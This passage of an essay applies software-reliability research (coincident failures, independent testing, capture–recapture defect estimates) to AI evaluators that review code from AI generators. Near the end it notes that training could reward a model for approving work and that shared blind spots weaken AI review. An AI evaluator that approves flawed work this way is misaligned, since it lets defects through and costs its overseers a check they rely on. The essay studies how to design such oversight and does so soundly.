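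The outlook is better if the two teams find different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In the example, suppose method B fails on 19% of the inputs that are easy for A and on 1% of those that are hard for A. Each method still fails on 10% of inputs, but they fail together on only 0.01 × 0.19, or 0.19%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

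Nobody can assume that two methods will complement each other this well. Littlewood and colleagues note that the correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data, and that the one negative example came from a rather contrived experiment. A different method can also fail too often to help. If B failed on 60% of A's easy inputs and 20% of its hard ones, A and B would fail together on 2.2% of inputs, compared with 1.81% for two programs made with method A.

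### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running a total of 23 models. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case test like the original one. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

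Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times as many as the 115 that independence predicts. The excess was about tenfold in 1986, but the lower ratio here doesn't mean that the agents' failures were more independent, because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, which greatly increases the number of joint failures expected by chance. Joint failures were 17.5 times as common as independence predicts among the Python programs alone, and 155 times as common among the Pascal programs.

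Geometry was again the main problem. Two of the specification's 15 conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents, though none of the Codex programs failed at all. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This one looks like the result of difficulty rather than ambiguity, since the mistake was in the geometry.

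Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, including those of the very poor program, and 68% of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, because at least two of their three programs went wrong on the same inputs.

One old specification is a narrow basis for conclusions about coding agents, and some of the models' training data may have included discussions of it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers 224 contest-style problems, twelve models and five programming languages. It compares the actual improvement from voting with the improvement expected if failures were independent.

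| How the programs in a group of three differ | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% |
| From different models | 44% |
| All in the same language | 37% |
| In different languages | 44% |
| All from the same prompting strategy | 41% |
| From different prompting strategies | 44% |

Using different models helped most, but it still achieved less than half of the possible gain. Adding two more programs to a mixed group didn't raise that share, and for groups from a single model the share fell to 24%. No combination beat the best single model. Groups that combined GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS were fully correct 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone. A team that has one clearly better model may therefore gain little from adding others.

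The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, than on ordinary inputs. The coupon's last valid day is also an edge case. Manual inspection showed that programs can fail different tests for the same reason. On one problem about connected values in a grid, 34 faulty programs failed 16 different combinations of tests, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, without checking how the values were arranged.

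In this study, stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The difference could come from the tasks, since Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, or from the choice of models, since the code study left out the largest ones. It is too early to say whether choosing a different model will become more or less useful as models improve.

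### Testers who did not write the code

Multi-version programming deals with faults while software is running. A separate tester looks for them before release, which is closer to what an AI evaluator does. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, distinguishes three kinds of independence for testers:

- *Technical independence* means that the testers did not develop the product and form their own understanding of the problem it is supposed to solve.
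- *Managerial independence* means that a separate organization decides what to examine and how, and can report problems without the developers' approval.
- *Financial independence* means that the developers do not control the testers' budget, so they can't stop an inconvenient investigation by cutting its funding.

Independent testing isn't always worth the effort. In the early 1980s, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory tried it on two medium-sized projects for spacecraft flight dynamics and compared them with two similar earlier projects. Page, McGarry and Card reported in 1984 that independent testing had not improved the software or helped the development process overall. Two projects are too few to show that independent testing is useless, and the earlier projects may have differed in other ways. But the result is still a warning, because outsiders must spend time learning a system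 before they can find much wrong with it.

Inspections, in which colleagues systematically read code or requirements to find defects, are easier to study in controlled experiments. In a study published in 1997, Porter and colleagues randomly varied how professional developers inspected a commercial product, using one or two teams with one, two or four reviewers each. Neither the number of teams nor the number of reviewers significantly changed how effectively the inspections found defects, but some combinations took much longer.

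Giving reviewers different jobs was more effective. In a 1995 experiment, Porter, Votta and Basili had graduate students look for faults in requirements documents. Some students followed a procedure aimed at one class of fault, while others used a general checklist or no set method. Detection rates were roughly 35% higher with the specialized procedures. Students who used them were better at finding the faults their procedure targeted and no worse at finding others. The general checklist was no better than no set method.

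This suggests that a team with two AI reviewers should give them different instructions. One might check dates and other boundaries while the other checks access rights. Changing the prompt did little to diversify the programs in the study of 224 problems, but those prompts only asked for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution and didn't direct the models towards different kinds of fault.

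### Reading code and running it

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended the theory of difficulty to fault-finding and illustrated it with an experiment in which students examined two simulated railway signalling programs. Each program had eight planted faults taken from real ones at signalling contractors. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested the running programs.

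On average, a reader missed 42.6% of the faults and a tester missed 48.3%. From the results for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues estimated the share that two people working separately would both miss. The last column shows the share expected if one person's misses were independent of the other's.

| Pair | Faults that both miss | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
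| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |

All three pairs consist of two different people, so the advantage of the mixed pair comes from the difference in method. Testers were worse than readers on average, yet adding a tester to a reader helped more than adding a second reader. The mixed pair did slightly better than independence predicts, because some faults that were hard to find by reading were easy to find by testing, and vice versa.

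Four of the 16 faults involved labels that describe the routes trains may take. Readers missed these 70% of the time and testers only 29% of the time. Readers missed the other faults 33% of the time and testers 55% of the time. Professional signalling engineers had also made mistakes when writing such labels and when checking a colleague's. A task that is hard to do correctly can be just as hard to check by reading, even for someone who had no part in the work, but running the program gives the tester a different kind of evidence.

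The pairs were calculated rather than observed as real teams, and the participants were students. On one of the two programs, the mixed pair did slightly worse than independence predicts, although it still beat both same-method pairs. The general argument is more secure. If people work separately, a mixed pair never misses more than the average of the two same-method pairs, because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative. It can still miss more than the better of the two. This rule would apply to two AI models as well as to reading and testing, but it doesn't guarantee a large difference.

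### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can also give an estimate of how many defects remain. Ecologists count fish with a similar method called *capture–recapture*. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 defects and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If that reviewer finds 60% of all defects, then 24 is 60% of the total:

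total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 36 different defects, so about four remain. Error seeding uses the same calculation, but with planted defects instead of the first reviewer's findings.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to find the same easy defects and miss the same hard ones. In an extreme case, the program might contain another 20 defects that neither reviewer can recognize. These would not change either reviewer's list, so the estimate would still be 40, although the true total is 60 and 24 defects remain undetected.

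The railway data show how large the error might be with real reviewers. If a program had 100 faults like those in the experiment, two readers would each find about 57, with 39 in common, and the formula would give a total of 84. It would give 79 for two testers and 106 for one reader and one tester, slightly too many because readers and testers tended to find different faults. AI reviewers can overlap even more. In Song's experiment, the overlap between Claude's and GPT-5.4's findings gives an estimate of 102 errors, but Song had planted 150.

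False alarms cause the opposite error. If six of the second reviewer's 24 findings in the original example were wrong, and none of the six was on the first reviewer's list, the correct calculation would be 30 × 18 / 18 = 30, not 40. A team must therefore check the findings before using the formula. Chance also affects the estimate. In the original example, an overlap of 15 would give 48 and an overlap of 21 would give 34.

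When both reviewers are sessions of the same model, a large overlap in their findings is particularly poor evidence that few defects remain. They may have found nearly everything, or they may keep finding the same things. A small overlap is more informative because, if the findings are real, it suggests that many defects remain.

### How far the comparison with AI evaluators goes

Builders can separate an evaluator from a generator in several ways, and each has a rough counterpart in human testing.

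| Arrangement | Closest human counterpart | What it can remove | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session of the same model | An author who has forgotten writing the code | The influence of earlier reasoning and of seeing the code as one's own | The same gaps in knowledge and the same misreadings |
| Different model | A second engineer | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Shared misreadings and defects that are hard for any reviewer |
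| Separate specification | A second analyst who talks to the customer | Errors in one interpretation of the request | Ambiguity in the customer's own words |
| Separate incentives | Managerial and financial independence | Pressure to approve | Honest mistakes |
| Running the program | A tester instead of a code reader | Errors that are hard to see in the code | Faults in features that nobody tries |

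A fresh session gives an evaluator only part of technical independence. The evaluator took no part in the conversation that produced the code, but it doesn't bring a new understanding of the problem. The groups of three programs from a single model realized only 27% of the gain that independence would allow, so separate sessions may achieve little without other differences. That figure is for writing programs, though, and reviewing may be different.

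A reviewer that uses a different model from the generator has a better chance of catching a misunderstanding, and this may matter more when the generator has already tested its work. In an invented example, a generator's 100 defects consist of 50 slips and 50 misreadings of the task. A reviewer using the same model misses 10% of the slips and 70% of the misreadings, while one using a different model misses 10% and 30%. Their false acceptance rates are 40% and 20%. If the generator's own tests first remove 45 of the slips, the rates rise to 65% and 28% because most of the remaining defects are misreadings, although both reviewers let fewer defects through in total.

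A fresh session or a different model doesn't help if the specification is wrong. All the programs in the 1986 experiment came from a single specification. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which researchers wrote two specifications independently, compared them, and fixed the faults before anyone wrote the program. In another project, one person wrote three specifications in different languages, so they were independent only in form. Something similar could happen when one model turns a user's request into both the generator's instructions and the evaluator's criteria. If it misreads the coupon's expiry date, the code will match the criteria even though both are wrong.

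The evaluator could instead write its criteria from the user's original request, before it sees the generator's plan or code. If those criteria conflicted with the generator's interpretation of the request, that would be a reason to ask the user, much as the signals in Gothenburg turned red when two programs produced different results.

But strict separation can also prevent useful communication. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against multi-version software for its 777 aircraft because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements. Rajasekaran's generator and evaluator face a similar trade-off when they negotiate a contract for each sprint. The discussion can expose a vague requirement, but it can also pass one agent's misunderstanding to the other.

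The analogy with human testers is weakest on incentives. An AI evaluator has no salary or promotion to protect, so a manager can't intimidate it. But the team that wants to ship the code usually writes the evaluator's instructions, chooses its threshold and pays for its reviews, so it can make the evaluator more lenient as a deadline approaches without having to persuade a reluctant tester. Training can also create something like an incentive if it rewards a model for approving work. The nearest equivalent to managerial and financial independence would be for someone outside the delivery team to control the evaluator's settings and budget and check its error rates.

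The human studies also leave out false rejections, which are half of the problem for an evaluator that can block a change. The theories of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller are about failures and missed faults, and the railway data record only missed faults. Adding a second, different reviewer with a veto increases false rejections. A vote among running programs has no direct equivalent of these rejections.

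AI reviewers also differ from human reviewers at scale. A company's 100 human reviewers have somewhat different blind spots, so one may catch a defect that another misses. If the company uses one model for all its reviews, every session has largely the same blind spots. A model that misreads expiry dates could accept the same faulty code for coupons in every shop it reviews, and an update to the model could change its mistakes everywhere at once.
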